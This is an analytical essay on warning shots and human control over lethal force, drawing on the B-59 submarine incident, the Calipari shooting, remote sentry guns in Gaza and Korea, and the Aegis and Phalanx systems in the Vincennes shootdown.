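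*Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, by the leader of the radio-intercept team on board, compares the explosions to sitting in a metal barrel while somebody hits it with a sledgehammer. The compartments were at 45 to 50 °C, the air was thick with carbon dioxide, and officers on duty were fainting. This went on for about four hours, which roughly fits the times in the American deck logs. After a stronger blast, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, who had been unable to reach the General Staff, lost his temper. Orlov recalls that Savitsky ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo, shouting that war might already have started and "we will sink them all". Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

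Burr and Blanton report that other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. But according to Peace News, which draws on Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, B-59's navigator and the officer responsible for its torpedo launchers agree with Orlov that Savitsky gave the order and then changed his mind. John Peterson, a retired American captain who had hunted B-59, acknowledged in 2002 that the charges might have sounded very different to the men inside the submarine.

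### Gunfire past the conning tower

Arkhipov (1997), in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, places the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower and fired more than 300 cannon shells, while destroyers cut across the bow and aimed their guns. These actions were closer to a conventional warning shot than the depth charges were, but the procedure sent to Moscow did not cover them. Arkhipov called them provocation.

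Savitsky's orders allowed him to use conventional weapons if he came under armed attack, so his response depended on whether he thought the aircraft was attacking. One to three seconds before the first burst of gunfire, the aircraft switched on searchlights that blinded everyone on the bridge. When Savitsky could see again, the shells were clearly passing alongside the boat. Arkhipov thought Savitsky might easily have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at it or around it.

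Other Soviet officers describe a closer call. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said that Savitsky did order a dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, and Savitsky could not get down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called him back. In the National Security Archive's summary, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. In the Peace News version, preparations were under way until Arkhipov shouted down to stop them. He had seen the *Cony* flashing an apology, ordered by its captain, William Morgan, for the aircraft's behaviour.

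Ketov and the other Soviet officers who described this exchange did not witness it. Arkhipov was there, but in 1997 he did not mention a nuclear torpedo order or his own part in stopping one. The accounts that agree there was an order to prepare the torpedo are therefore better evidence that Savitsky feared an attack than of how close he came to firing.

A different submarine's captain reacted more calmly to similar signals. On 31 October, B-36 surfaced after 35 hours of pursuit. Helicopters dropped practice charges nearby, and the crew of the destroyer *Cecil* asked in Russian whether the submariners needed help. The captain later wrote that he had seen no aggressive actions by the surface ships, although a report that the submarine commanders drafted in December described a torpedo attack on B-36. The question in Russian may have helped keep him calm, and so may the timing, since the worst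 of the crisis had passed.

### The shooting of Nicola Calipari

A driver approaching armed soldiers has only seconds to interpret a warning, far less than the hours B-59's officers had to think about the explosions. Insurgents kidnapped the Italian journalist Giuliana Sgrena near Baghdad in early February 2005. On 4 March, the Italian intelligence officer Nicola Calipari secured her release and was travelling with her when American soldiers opened fire on their car. The gunfire killed Calipari, who had thrown himself in front of Sgrena, and wounded her and the driver.

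The soldiers told investigators that the car was speeding and the driver had ignored repeated warnings, including shots in the air, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Clears Troops in Italian's Death*. The driver, who was also an Italian officer, and Sgrena disputed this account.

Brigadier General Peter Vangjel completed the US Army's investigation on 29 April. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reported that he called the death a tragic accident and recommended no disciplinary action, and that the Army concluded the soldiers had not been negligent. That finding is about the soldiers' conduct, and soldiers can give every warning their orders require, without negligence, and still not be understood.

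The car's speed determines how much time each warning gives the driver. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that soldiers shine a light at a car 120 metres away, fire a warning shot at 80 metres and fire at the car at 40 metres. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a warning, then brakes hard on a dry road, slowing by 7 metres per second every second.

At 40 km/h, a driver needs about 25 metres to stop. One who misses the light but obeys the warning shot stops about 55 metres from the soldiers, before reaching the 40-metre line where they fire at the car. At 80 km/h, a driver needs about 69 metres. One who obeys the light still stops in time, but one who reacts only to the warning shot is still braking when the car crosses the 40-metre line, less than two seconds after the shot. The soldiers then fire at someone who has understood the warning and is obeying it. At night, from the front,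 they may not be able to tell that the car is slowing.

The example also assumes that the driver knows what the warning means. A burst that hits the water ahead of a boat makes a visible splash, but a driver may see nothing of a shot in the air except perhaps a flash. In a city where insurgents kidnap foreigners, a driver who hears gunfire may reasonably decide to speed up. Signs in the local language, barriers that force cars to slow down and a light that drivers recognise can all help before anyone fires a shot.

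Counting the civilians killed in such encounters would measure the harm but not how often drivers misunderstood the warnings. To learn that, an army would also need to record the warnings that worked and ask the drivers who stopped what they had thought was happening. Reports by the soldiers who fired are a poor substitute, because a driver who never noticed a warning looks much the same to them as one who ignored it.

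A warning shot can also kill someone directly. Martins describes James Mowris, an American soldier whose platoon chased two men in Somalia on 14 February 1993. The platoon leader and a sergeant fired into the air to make the men stop. Mowris followed one of them into some bushes and fired what he later called a warning shot into the dirt. The man, Osman Asir, died. A court-martial convicted Mowris of negligent homicide, though a senior officer later set the conviction aside.

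The panel also criticised the platoon's leaders for using warning shots against civilians "who were suspect only because they were running away". The shots gave the men another reason to run, which the soldiers already treated as suspicious. Cases like this help explain why some rules of engagement ban warning shots altogether.

### The argument from misunderstanding

One argument for leaving the choice to a person is that people can notice when others have misunderstood a warning. The best example from 1962 is Morgan's apology, if the account is accurate. An aircraft from his own side had frightened the submarine's crew, and he realised how its behaviour must have looked to them. He had no written procedure for apologising to a Soviet submarine, but he used a signal lamp to correct the impression. Arkhipov could read the message because he was still on the tower.

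A person can also decide that silence does not mean defiance. An assistant secretary of defense had said on 24 October that the United States would act against submarines that did not surface after a signal. B-59 did not surface after the first charges, but the destroyers waited nearly four hours for it to come up. A weapon that applied the assistant secretary's statement literally might have attacked long before then.

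But the American captains may have waited without understanding the crew's predicament. They had the submarine surrounded and its batteries were running down, so they lost little by waiting. A machine could also wait for the batteries to run down, if someone had thought to include that instruction. For much of the afternoon and evening, the people on the destroyers apparently did not realise how the signals felt from inside the submarine, and Peterson did not make his acknowledgement until forty years later.

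People also need enough time and information to notice a misunderstanding. The soldiers who shot at Calipari's car had seconds to judge the driver's intentions from the car's movements. The officer with ten seconds to stop the warning burst near the dhow would have little better chance of exercising judgement as Morgan did.

Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, asks what would have happened if a computer chip had made the decision on B-59. He tells the better-known version of the story, in which Soviet rules prevented a launch because Arkhipov refused his consent. Leys argues that with the right rules, autonomous weapons might improve compliance with the law on going to war and prevent unintended escalation. But he also cites the weapons analyst Paul Scharre's warning that a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could still fire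 when humans wished it had not.

The answer to Leys's question depends on what the chip was designed to recognise, and we can't know which design a navy would have chosen. Searchlights would not have blinded the chip, and with suitable sensors it might have calculated that the aircraft's shells were going to miss. It could have done better than a blinded captain. But if its designers had classified any cannon fire within a certain distance as an attack, it would have made the mistake that Arkhipov feared, with no one on the tower to stop it.

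### The argument that fear distorts judgement

The opposing argument is that people are bad at this decision when it matters most. Savitsky was exhausted, overheated and cut off from his superiors, and he seems to have mistaken a signal for the start of a war. A machine would not fire out of panic or anger. If only the machine were at risk, its owner could also let an ambiguous boat or car come much closer before using force. The roboticist Ronald Arkin cites human fear as part of his case for armed robots.

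The 1962 accounts support the claim that stress distorts judgement, but they do not show that removing fear would always make a commander more restrained. On another of the four submarines, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. According to an account by Huchthausen that Burr and Blanton repeat, he then told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it, "because we would go up with it if we did". Shumkov's concern for his own life was a reason not to fire, and a machine would need a different one.

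Waiting to fire is still risky when an uncrewed gun is protecting people. Martins describes how a truck circled a parking lot beside the US Marine barracks in Beirut on 23 October 1983, gathered speed and crashed through a wire barrier. A sentry watched the unfamiliar truck without firing. It reached the building and exploded, killing 241 Marines and sailors. A robot could have waited without putting a sentry at risk, but the people in the barracks would have been in the same danger. McNamara had similarly warned that delaying an attack on a submarine could endanger the destroyers.

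The fear argument is strongest where an attack on the gun would destroy only equipment. At a checkpoint, an army could put the soldiers behind blast walls some distance away and leave a remotely controlled gun and loudspeaker by the road. The soldiers could then let a car that ignored the light keep coming, perhaps until it reached a physical barrier, without endangering themselves.

That arrangement does not require the gun to choose its own targets. A soldier at a screen has much less to fear than one standing in the road, and can still decide whether to fire a warning shot. But the soldier would be judging the driver through a camera, which might not show a frightened face or a foot on the brake.

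## Armed sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders

In about 2008, Israel began using remote-controlled machine guns on towers along the Gaza fence, which soldiers fired from rooms several kilometres away. Around the same time, South Korea was testing armed robots near the demilitarized zone (DMZ), the strip about four kilometres wide that separates it from North Korea. The best known of these guns are Sentry Tech, from the Israeli arms company Rafael, and two South Korean designs: the SGR-A1, which Samsung Techwin developed with Korea University, and the Super aEgis II, from the smaller firm DoDAAM.

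All three let a soldier warn or shoot someone from a safe distance. Manufacturers and outside experts contradict one another about what the Korean guns can do with no soldier involved, so this is harder to establish.

### A battalion commander's warning shot

Each Sentry Tech tower has a camera and a machine gun under a metal dome, which opens when an operator presses a button. Haaretz's *Lethal joysticks* (2010), a newspaper report from the school where the operators train, gives the fullest account of how the army authorises a shot.

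The operators are young women who have already worked as lookouts. Each lookout watches one stretch of land until she knows it well and can recognise the people who live there. If the way someone walks or what he is carrying makes her think he is a threat, she reports him, which the army calls "incriminating". Her shift commander checks the screen and, if she agrees, passes the case to the battalion's operations room. The battalion commander or his deputy then decides whether to fire. A specially qualified lookout sits down at the controls only after the order to fire. The gun has two safety catches, and an officer in the next room works one of them, so she can't fire alone.

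The commander also has milder options, according to Major Uri Avital of the army's Field Intelligence Corps. Sometimes he only has the dome opened, because Palestinians have learned what happens after that, and sometimes he orders a shot near a person to scare them away without harming them.

This is perhaps the clearest public example of a commander choosing a warning shot from a remotely operated gun. But Avital was describing practice to a journalist, and the army's orders for opening fire may differ. Sentry Tech is also not autonomous, because a soldier aims and fires it.

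A stronger claim has since spread that the guns mainly fire warning shots when they fire at all. It appears alongside the claim that authorisation takes less than two minutes, and both seem to come from Avital's interview. But Avital said "sometimes" and gave no proportion. The army refused to say how many people were shot in the first two years, but Haaretz reported that it was apparently several dozen. The first reported killing seems to have been in December 2008, during an Israeli offensive in Gaza.

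The American military news site StrategyPage (2010) wrote that the guns had killed dozens of people and that many more had fled when the guns opened fire. If that is right, it might help explain the word "mainly", but it doesn't show that the shots were warnings, because people also run from shots meant to hit them.

Two minutes is enough time to warn someone who is walking towards the fence but not someone who is running. If a lookout spots a man 300 metres away and the commander takes the full two minutes, a man walking at a normal 1.4 metres per second is still about 130 metres from the fence. The commander has another minute and a half to fire a warning shot and watch his reaction. A man running at 5 metres per second reaches the fence after one minute, before the commander has authorised a shot. Haaretz does not say whether the commander must repeat the procedure between a warning shot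 and a shot at the person.

The lookouts at a command centre at Kissufim switch to radar when fog makes the cameras useless, according to Haaretz's *IDF's newest heroes* (2010). Radar can show that someone is there, but probably not how he walks or what he is carrying. A commander who orders a warning shot in fog would therefore know much less about the person he is warning and about who else is nearby.

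Some people who come too close to the fence have ordinary reasons to be there. Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) reported that Israel's limits on approaching the fence cut Gazans off from valuable farmland. Israel says it needs the limits to stop rocket fire. When someone came too near, a soldier in the observation room marked the spot on her screen, which set off a siren and sent the location to commanders or troops in the field. A farmer who wants to reach his field may understand a warning shot and still come back the next day.

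The previous section argued that a soldier at a screen has less reason to fire out of fear. We can't tell from Gaza whether such soldiers fire less, because nobody has published how often operators watched someone approach and held fire. Distance may also make it easier to use force often. In the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022), residents of the Al Arub refugee camp said that newer remote-controlled turrets had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas.

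### Conflicting accounts of the SGR-A1

South Korea originally hoped robots would replace many of the soldiers on its border. SpaceWar, a defence news site, reported that the Defense Ministry planned to deploy armed robots as early as 2007. But after a year-long test, the army halted the plan because the sensors failed to detect refugees and North Korean troops, according to StrategyPage's *Humans 1, Technology 0* (2008). The army tried again in 2010, with two robots that cost $334,000 each, Popular Science (2010) reported.

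The SGR-A1 has cameras, heat and motion detectors and a light machine gun. In the most elaborate accounts, it asks an intruder for a code and listens for the answer. If the right code does not come quickly, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use a deadlier weapon. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, from 2007, found no sign that the robot could warn anyone, and said it appeared to have no speakers or microphones.

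The Register was probably wrong, or at least out of date by 2010. Its article appeared before the robots were in place, and its only evidence was that Samsung had not mentioned a warning. Samsung Techwin's brochure, *Samsung SGR Series*, describes a device for speaking to people remotely, warning them or sounding a very loud alarm. The brochure advertises a range of products for sites such as airports and dams, so it doesn't prove that the border robots had the device. But Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010), citing the Yonhap news agency, reports that South Korean army officials said the robot could warn intruders.

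It is less clear who gives the warning. The brochure suggests that an operator speaks through the robot, whereas the accounts of a code suggest that software runs the exchange. A South Korean patrol returning in the dark could give a code, but a North Korean defector could not know it and would have to surrender in some way that the robot or its operator recognised.

Velez-Green (2015), then at the think tank Center for a New American Security, defended the robot in *The South Korean Sentry* and collected the evidence on whether it can also fire by itself. He cites a report for the US Office of Naval Research by California Polytechnic State University, which describes both manual firing by a soldier and a fully automatic mode. Roboticist Ronald Arkin and several news outlets also describe the robot as autonomous. Samsung denied this in 2007, insisting that a person had to turn a key before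 pressing the fire button. In 2010 its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said that the robots could not fire automatically.

Velez-Green finds the reports of an automatic mode reliable, partly because of a remark by Myung Ho Yoo, who led Samsung's design team. Yoo said in 2007 that a human, not the robot, should make the final decision to shoot. Velez-Green takes this to imply that the robot can make that decision. But Yoo could have said the same of a gun built to wait for a human order, so the remark is weak evidence either way.

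The best evidence on how South Korea used the robots comes from reporting on the 2010 trial. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, reported that people in a nearby command centre operated them remotely. Popular Science described the robot alerting an operator, who then tried to identify the intruder by sound and video. Samsung's engineers knew the design better than any journalist, but the company had a commercial reason to deny an automatic mode. The university report deserves less weight on the trial because it was written in 2008, before the trial took place. News stories that may repeat one another deserve even less.

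In a photo caption, Human Rights Watch describes the robot as a "precursor" to a fully autonomous weapon and says it fires if a human grants the command. Because the group campaigns against autonomous weapons and had reason to stress the robot's independence, its description makes a human decision during the trial more credible.

So in 2010 a soldier very probably decided whether to fire. The design may have included an automatic mode, but there is no good evidence that South Korea ever switched it on. It is also unknown whether a challenge plays without an operator, how long the robot waits for an answer, and how many robots stayed on the border after the trial.

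When South Korea's Commerce Ministry unveiled the robot, it said the robot could fire a machine gun or rubber bullets, according to The New York Sun's *Armed Robots May Patrol Korean Border*. Computerworld's *South Korea deploys robots armed with machine guns at DMZ border* described the rubber bullets as a warning, but if the robot aims them at a person, they are a milder form of force rather than warning shots.

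### The lock on the Super aEgis II

There is less doubt that the Super aEgis II can fire by itself. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* says it uses computer vision to detect and fire at people up to three kilometres away, and reports that DoDAAM has sold more than 30 to other governments.

DoDAAM unveiled the gun in December 2010. The company said in 2015 that the original version could fire automatically, but that customers asked for safeguards because they feared the gun would make a mistake. An operator now enters a password to unlock the gun and then gives a separate order to fire. DoDAAM must have added the lock before mid-2015, though the exact date is unclear.

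The lock exists because the buyers were cautious, so another buyer could ask for something different. According to StrategyPage (2020), customers can have most of the safety features changed so that the gun detects targets and then fires on them automatically. StrategyPage adds that remote operators fire the gun more often than it fires automatically, and that nobody knows whether it has ever hit a person in automatic mode.

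Before it fires, the gun gives a spoken warning through a loudspeaker that StrategyPage says people can hear from 3,000 metres away. In daylight its sensors can also detect a person at 3,000 metres, while the machine gun can hit an individual at about 2,000 metres. Someone walking towards the gun at 1.4 metres per second would take about twelve minutes to cross the ground where the gun can warn him but not reliably hit him. At night the sensors detect people only at 2,200 metres, so he would cross it in less than two and a half minutes. Hills and trees would often shorten both times. An early spoken warning still gives the operator time to watch for a reaction before deciding what to do.

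A sentry gun may fail to fire when a commander orders a warning shot, and the people approaching would then hear nothing. In May 2020, four North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post. South Korean soldiers fired back, but a remote-controlled gun failed to fire during the exchange. StrategyPage identifies the gun as a Super aEgis II but gives no source, and the army blamed only a "system problem".

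### Spoken warnings and ordered shots

| Step | SGR-A1 | Super aEgis II | Sentry Tech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensors and software | Sensors and software | Cameras or radar, with a lookout watching |
| Challenge | A spoken demand for a code, in some accounts | A message over the loudspeaker | None in the public accounts |
| Warning | Voice or alarm | Loudspeaker | An open dome or a shot near the person |
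| Authorisation | An operator, in the 2010 trial | An operator, who unlocks the gun | The battalion commander or his deputy |
| Firing | An operator; the automatic mode is disputed | An operator, or software in automatic mode | A qualified lookout, after an officer releases the second safety catch |

The Korean guns can broadcast a spoken challenge to an intruder, but their public descriptions do not mention live warning shots. In Gaza the commander can order a warning shot, but no public account of Sentry Tech describes a spoken challenge. Language may explain part of this difference, since soldiers and intruders in the DMZ both speak Korean. North Korean soldiers on the far side of the DMZ might also mistake a burst in their direction for an attack.

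An automated spoken warning is easy to justify because a mistaken one does little harm. Intruders in the DMZ are usually animals, according to StrategyPage, but a designer can let software play the message after every detection and tolerate hundreds of false alarms. If the same software fired a burst near every animal, it would soon hit something or provoke a dispute with North Korea.

A warning shot also needs a second aiming point, because tracking software normally points the gun at the person it has detected. An operator or programmer has to choose a spot close enough for that person to notice the shot and far enough away to be safe, with nobody behind it. At 1,000 metres, an error of a third of a degree moves the burst by nearly six metres. A good gun mount should be more accurate than that, but software can't easily detect a second person lying in the grass.

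A recorded warning can threaten fire before any officer has looked at the screen, but local people may learn to ignore it if nobody ever follows up the threat. In Gaza, a commander who opens the gun's dome to frighten someone without shooting is relying on people's memory of earlier times when it opened and the gun fired.

Automating the spoken warning could make a warning shot less likely. If the screen shows that the gun has already played a warning, the operator may treat the warning stage as finished and fire directly at the intruder. But the intruder may not have heard the message, especially from two or three kilometres away in wind. The operator needs to know what message the gun played and when, and should still be able to order a warning shot.

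### Velez-Green's case for automatic guns

Velez-Green argues that an automatic SGR-A1 could help prevent a war. He writes that leaders often attack when they expect to improve their position and think they have a good chance of winning. Strong defences lower that chance, and losing a war they started is usually worse for them than keeping the status quo.

Human guards get tired, bored and frightened, so even a remotely operated robot should notice intruders sooner. But one operator may have to control several robots, and attackers who come in waves or cross at several places could overwhelm him. A sniper could also escape while the operator approves a shot. Velez-Green therefore prefers an operator-supervised gun, which does not wait for approval. South Korea's defences are thin along the 250-kilometre demilitarised zone, and Seoul is only 35 miles to the south. Guns that hold off attackers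 until reinforcements arrive would help deter a North Korean attack by making it more likely to fail.

How much automatic fire adds to deterrence depends on how tempting an attack would be without it. Suppose North Korea would gain 10 units of value from a successful attack and lose 20 from a failed one. It gains on average from attacking only if its chance of success is above two-thirds. If automatic fire cuts that chance from 70 to 60 percent, it prevents an attack. If remotely operated guns have already cut it to 30 percent, automatic fire prevents nothing, because North Korea would not have attacked anyway. Velez-Green does not estimate the chance of success with either kind of gun.

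The Register doubted that the guns would matter much in a full invasion, because heavier weapons could easily destroy a fixed machine-gun post. It saw the robots mainly as a sacrificial tripwire. Hamas exploited a similar weakness on 7 October 2023, when it used drones to attack remote-controlled guns and cameras along the Gaza fence as its fighters crossed. An automatic gun might have kept firing after losing contact with its operator, but explosives could still have destroyed it.

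Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because a gun deters North Korea only if North Korea believes it will fire. Yet Velez-Green himself writes that neither Samsung nor the South Korean government could admit to an automatic mode, because of the bad publicity. Rumours may deter to some extent, but a government that wanted the full benefit would have to stop denying the mode and announce it.

Campaigners fear that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage for the side that owns them, and therefore more likely. Velez-Green replies that this does not apply to a fixed, short-range gun, which can't be used to conquer anything. He accepts that governments might call offensive weapons defensive, so he wants public limits on where the guns may stand and how far they may shoot, and some way to verify those limits.

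He also concedes that sensors could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. An operator could shut down a gun that was firing at the wrong people, but perhaps too late for the first victims. The SGR-A1's machine gun can fire up to 1,000 rounds a minute, so an operator who reacts in two seconds stops it after about 33 rounds.

He would therefore use automatic guns only where civilians do not go. He considers the DMZ such a place because most North Korean refugees escape through China. He writes that Samsung programmed the robot to treat every person there as an enemy. However, StrategyPage reports that most of the people guards detect and warn in the DMZ are North Koreans trying to escape.

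Both claims can be true. In an invented example, if 1,000 people flee North Korea in a year and only five cross the DMZ, 99.5 percent of refugees avoid it. But if two North Korean soldiers also cross to attack, five of the seven people in front of the guns are refugees. The route that most refugees take therefore can't justify treating everyone in the DMZ as an enemy. StrategyPage adds that a warning usually persuades people to identify themselves or turn back, which is a good reason to give one.

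Velez-Green's argument is strongest for a mass attack, when there is no time for warnings and little doubt about what the attackers want. It is weaker for a single person walking through the DMZ, who may be a defector, a lost soldier or a scout. The operator usually has time to speak to him and consider a warning shot. South Korea could allow automatic fire only after a senior commander had declared that an invasion was under way, and require a human order for every shot at other times. That would keep much of the deterrent, although a surprise attack might succeed before anyone switched the guns to automatic fire.

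### What armies were testing by 2026

No public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to explain how South Korea or Israel now sets up any of the three guns. StrategyPage's *AI And Drones On The Korean DMZ* (2026) says that South Korea installed unmanned towers with sensors and machine guns sixteen years earlier. It also describes two incursions by North Korean soldiers, who retreated when South Korean soldiers fired on them, but it does not say whether the South Koreans aimed to miss.

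South Korea has fewer young men to guard the border each year and is looking at other machines. Shin (2026), in *South Korea Exploring Using Hyundai Robots as Army Numbers Fall*, reported that the Defense Ministry was considering Hyundai robots for front-line surveillance and logistics, but only in noncombat roles. The army has also begun testing squads of soldiers, drones, legged robots and autonomous vehicles in Gangwon Province, according to the OECD's *South Korean Army Tests AI-Enabled Manned-Unmanned Combat Squads* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards. The entry does not describe who would decide to fire.

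An audible warning no longer has to come from an armed sentry. Janes, a defence publisher, describes an unarmed Korean surveillance robot that runs along a rail and can automatically alert the control centre or sound a warning at whatever is moving. If a person keeps coming, soldiers have to decide what to do next, and any warning shot would have to come from them or from a separate weapon.

Israel has also put guns on vehicles. The Defense Post's *Israel Deploys Semi-Autonomous Machine Gun Robot to Gaza Border* describes the Jaguar, which can drive itself to a chosen place, avoid obstacles and carry a remote-controlled loudspeaker. Soldiers can speak to people at the fence through the loudspeaker, a capability that published accounts of Sentry Tech don't mention. But a warning shot is harder to plan from a moving gun, because what lies behind the aiming point changes as the vehicle moves.

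Automatic fire seems to have advanced faster against uncrewed aircraft. In May 2025, Ukraine unveiled Sky Sentinel, a gun turret that reportedly shot down an attack drone without human input. An attack drone won't respond to a loudspeaker or a warning shot, so the turret's designers could leave warnings out.

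## Automatic defences on warships

The designers of Sky Sentinel could leave warnings out because an attack drone has nobody aboard. Anti-ship missiles have nobody aboard either, and since the 1980s navies have had weapons that can fire at them automatically. Two American examples are the Aegis combat system, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles, and Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun for stopping missiles that get past the ship's other defences.

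The US cruiser *Vincennes* carried both systems on 3 July 1988, when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The captain, not either system, decided to fire, and he launched the missiles himself by turning a key.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic

In manual mode, an operator chooses the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode, the system handles some steps, such as ranking threats and picking a weapon for each, then waits for an operator. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever meets the conditions the crew loaded earlier, unless somebody stops it. An American specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, requires writers to describe all three modes for fighting aircraft, submarines and surface ships, and for bombarding the shore. The choice of mode is therefore not limited to missile defence.

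A single setting can determine whether a ship's defences are semi-automatic or automatic. The Ship Self-Defense System, another American system, combines data from several sensors and ranks the threats. According to a training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, it can then recommend that operators engage or, in automatic mode, fire the weapons, jam the attacker electronically, launch decoys, or do some combination of these. The text does not list a warning shot among the responses.

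According to *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, Phalanx has an automatic anti-air mode and a manual mode, and sailors can control it from a local or remote panel. The best public record of how a crew set it in combat is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). One of the two Phalanx guns on the *Vincennes* was out of order that morning, and the other was in automatic mode with "hold fire" on. This combination presumably let the gun search for targets while a separate control kept it from shooting, so the crew could release it quickly if a missile appeared.

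Aegis works on a larger scale and can track more than 100 targets at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), classes Aegis as a human-supervised autonomous weapon, which earlier sections called an operator-supervised system. Its automatic mode is for large air or missile raids that would overwhelm human operators. The crew can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

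### What the crew loads in advance

Aegis operators control the system's computers with "doctrine statements", each of which pairs a set of conditions with an automatic action. The crew enter the statements by hand to suit the threat and the surroundings. Many statements only label a radar contact or alert an operator rather than fire a weapon.

The U.S. Department of Defense published some of the statements that were active on the *Vincennes*. One labelled unknown aircraft "assumed enemy", but only if they were above 55,000 feet and flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. Flight 655 never exceeded about 13,500 feet and was flying at 383 knots when the missiles hit it. Other statements were set to alert operators to approaching aircraft 45 to 55 miles away, and again at 15 to 30 miles. The airliner flew through the second band, but no contact set off these alerts during the engagement, and the published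 conditions do not make clear why. None of the legible statements was an instruction to launch a missile.

The airliner got its hostile label from the task force's written directives, which told crews to identify every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". This covered airliners from takeoff. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, promised afterwards to correct this guidance. The written engagement doctrine on the *Vincennes* was much broader than the conditions in the ship's computer. A reader told only that the ship's doctrine had classed Flight 655 as a likely enemy might wrongly blame the software.

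The captain's standing orders let only the captain and the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the combat information centre, release weapons. The officer coordinating air defence did not have this authority. A statement that set the ship to fire automatically would release weapons in advance, so one of those two would presumably have to approve it.

Captains were delegating the decision to open fire long before they had computers. An old U.S. Pacific Fleet gunnery doctrine for use against torpedo planes and dive bombers made the commanding officer responsible for that decision, but advised delegating it to subordinates when time was short. Loading a firing condition into Aegis is a similar delegation, though to a computer rather than a gunner.

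A crew could in principle load a condition under which the system fires a warning burst, but a warning shot is only useful if the shooter then waits to see how the target responds. Automatic modes are meant to remove this delay. Public descriptions of these modes do not mention warning shots. The omission is therefore probably deliberate, though none of the descriptions gives a reason.

### A missile that arrives in 67 seconds

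Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying straight at the ship at 300 metres a second. It will arrive in about 67 seconds. If the crew take 15 seconds to check the contact, tell an officer and get an order to fire, the missile covers 4.5 kilometres and is still 15.5 kilometres away. A person can make this decision, but has to make it quickly.

Suppose four missiles arrive together and the officer deals with them one at a time. The officer reaches the fourth decision after a minute, when the last missile is 2 kilometres away and less than 7 seconds from impact. A computer can assess all four at once. This speed argument for automatic fire becomes stronger with every additional missile.

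A warning shot would achieve nothing against an incoming missile. Nobody is aboard to obey it, and the commander would learn nothing about the missile's purpose from seeing it fly on. During a five-second warning, the missile would come 1.5 kilometres closer. The commander has to choose earlier whether to switch on automatic fire and under what conditions.

Those conditions can be narrow enough to exclude most innocent aircraft. A crew might tell the system to fire only at contacts that are below 300 metres, faster than 500 knots, heading for the ship and not answering the electronic check for friendly aircraft. The imaginary missile flies at about 583 knots. The U.S. Department of Defense found that Airbus airliners of the type that flew as Flight 655 normally climb at 350 to 370 knots and cruise at 450 to 460. At those speeds they would not meet the speed condition, even at low altitude.

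Fast military aircraft are harder to exclude. Iranian F-14 fighters had reached 500 to 550 knots during intercepts, and an American fighter with a broken transponder might return to its carrier just as fast and at low altitude. An officer who knew it was coming would want the "hold fire" control.

### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* and the frigate *Elmer Montgomery* were fighting Iranian gunboats, one of which had fired on the cruiser's helicopter. Flight 655 took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The ships were still fighting the gunboats when the airliner crashed into the sea.

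| Time (UTC) | Distance in nautical miles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | The ship's radar detects the aircraft just after take-off |
| 06:49–06:50 | About 40 | The crew begin radio warnings, and some of them hear a report of an F-14 |
| 06:51 | 28 | Captain Will Rogers reports that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Rogers holds fire, and the crew point a fire-control radar at the aircraft |
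| 06:53 | 15 to 16 | The frigate *Sides* sends the last warning, and Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54:05 | About 12, calculated from the aircraft's speed | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The F-14 report spread after an operator briefly received a military transponder code that Iranian F-14s used. Investigators thought the signal might have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The airliner transmitted a civilian code throughout. One officer suggested the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the combat information centre questioned the F-14 label.

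The *Vincennes* sent five warnings on 243.0 MHz, the military distress frequency, and four on 121.5 MHz, the international one. The task force's briefing for arriving ships had said that commercial aircraft would not answer on the military frequency, so more than half the warnings had little chance of reaching an airline pilot. American ships in the Gulf each had a single VHF radio, which they kept tuned to 121.5 MHz. Changing its preset frequencies could take an hour or more, so the crew could not quickly switch to the channel the pilot was using to talk to air traffic control.

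The pilot, Captain Rezaian, probably heard none of the warnings, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. He was busy climbing and was likely listening to controllers at Bandar Abbas and Tehran. Even on a distress frequency, he might not have known that the warnings were for him. The Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one transmission was clear enough for him to know that. The *Sides* sent it about 40 seconds before the *Vincennes* launched its missiles. Rogers turned the key 17 seconds before launch, so a pilot who understood the message at once had roughly 23 seconds to turn away before Rogers did so.

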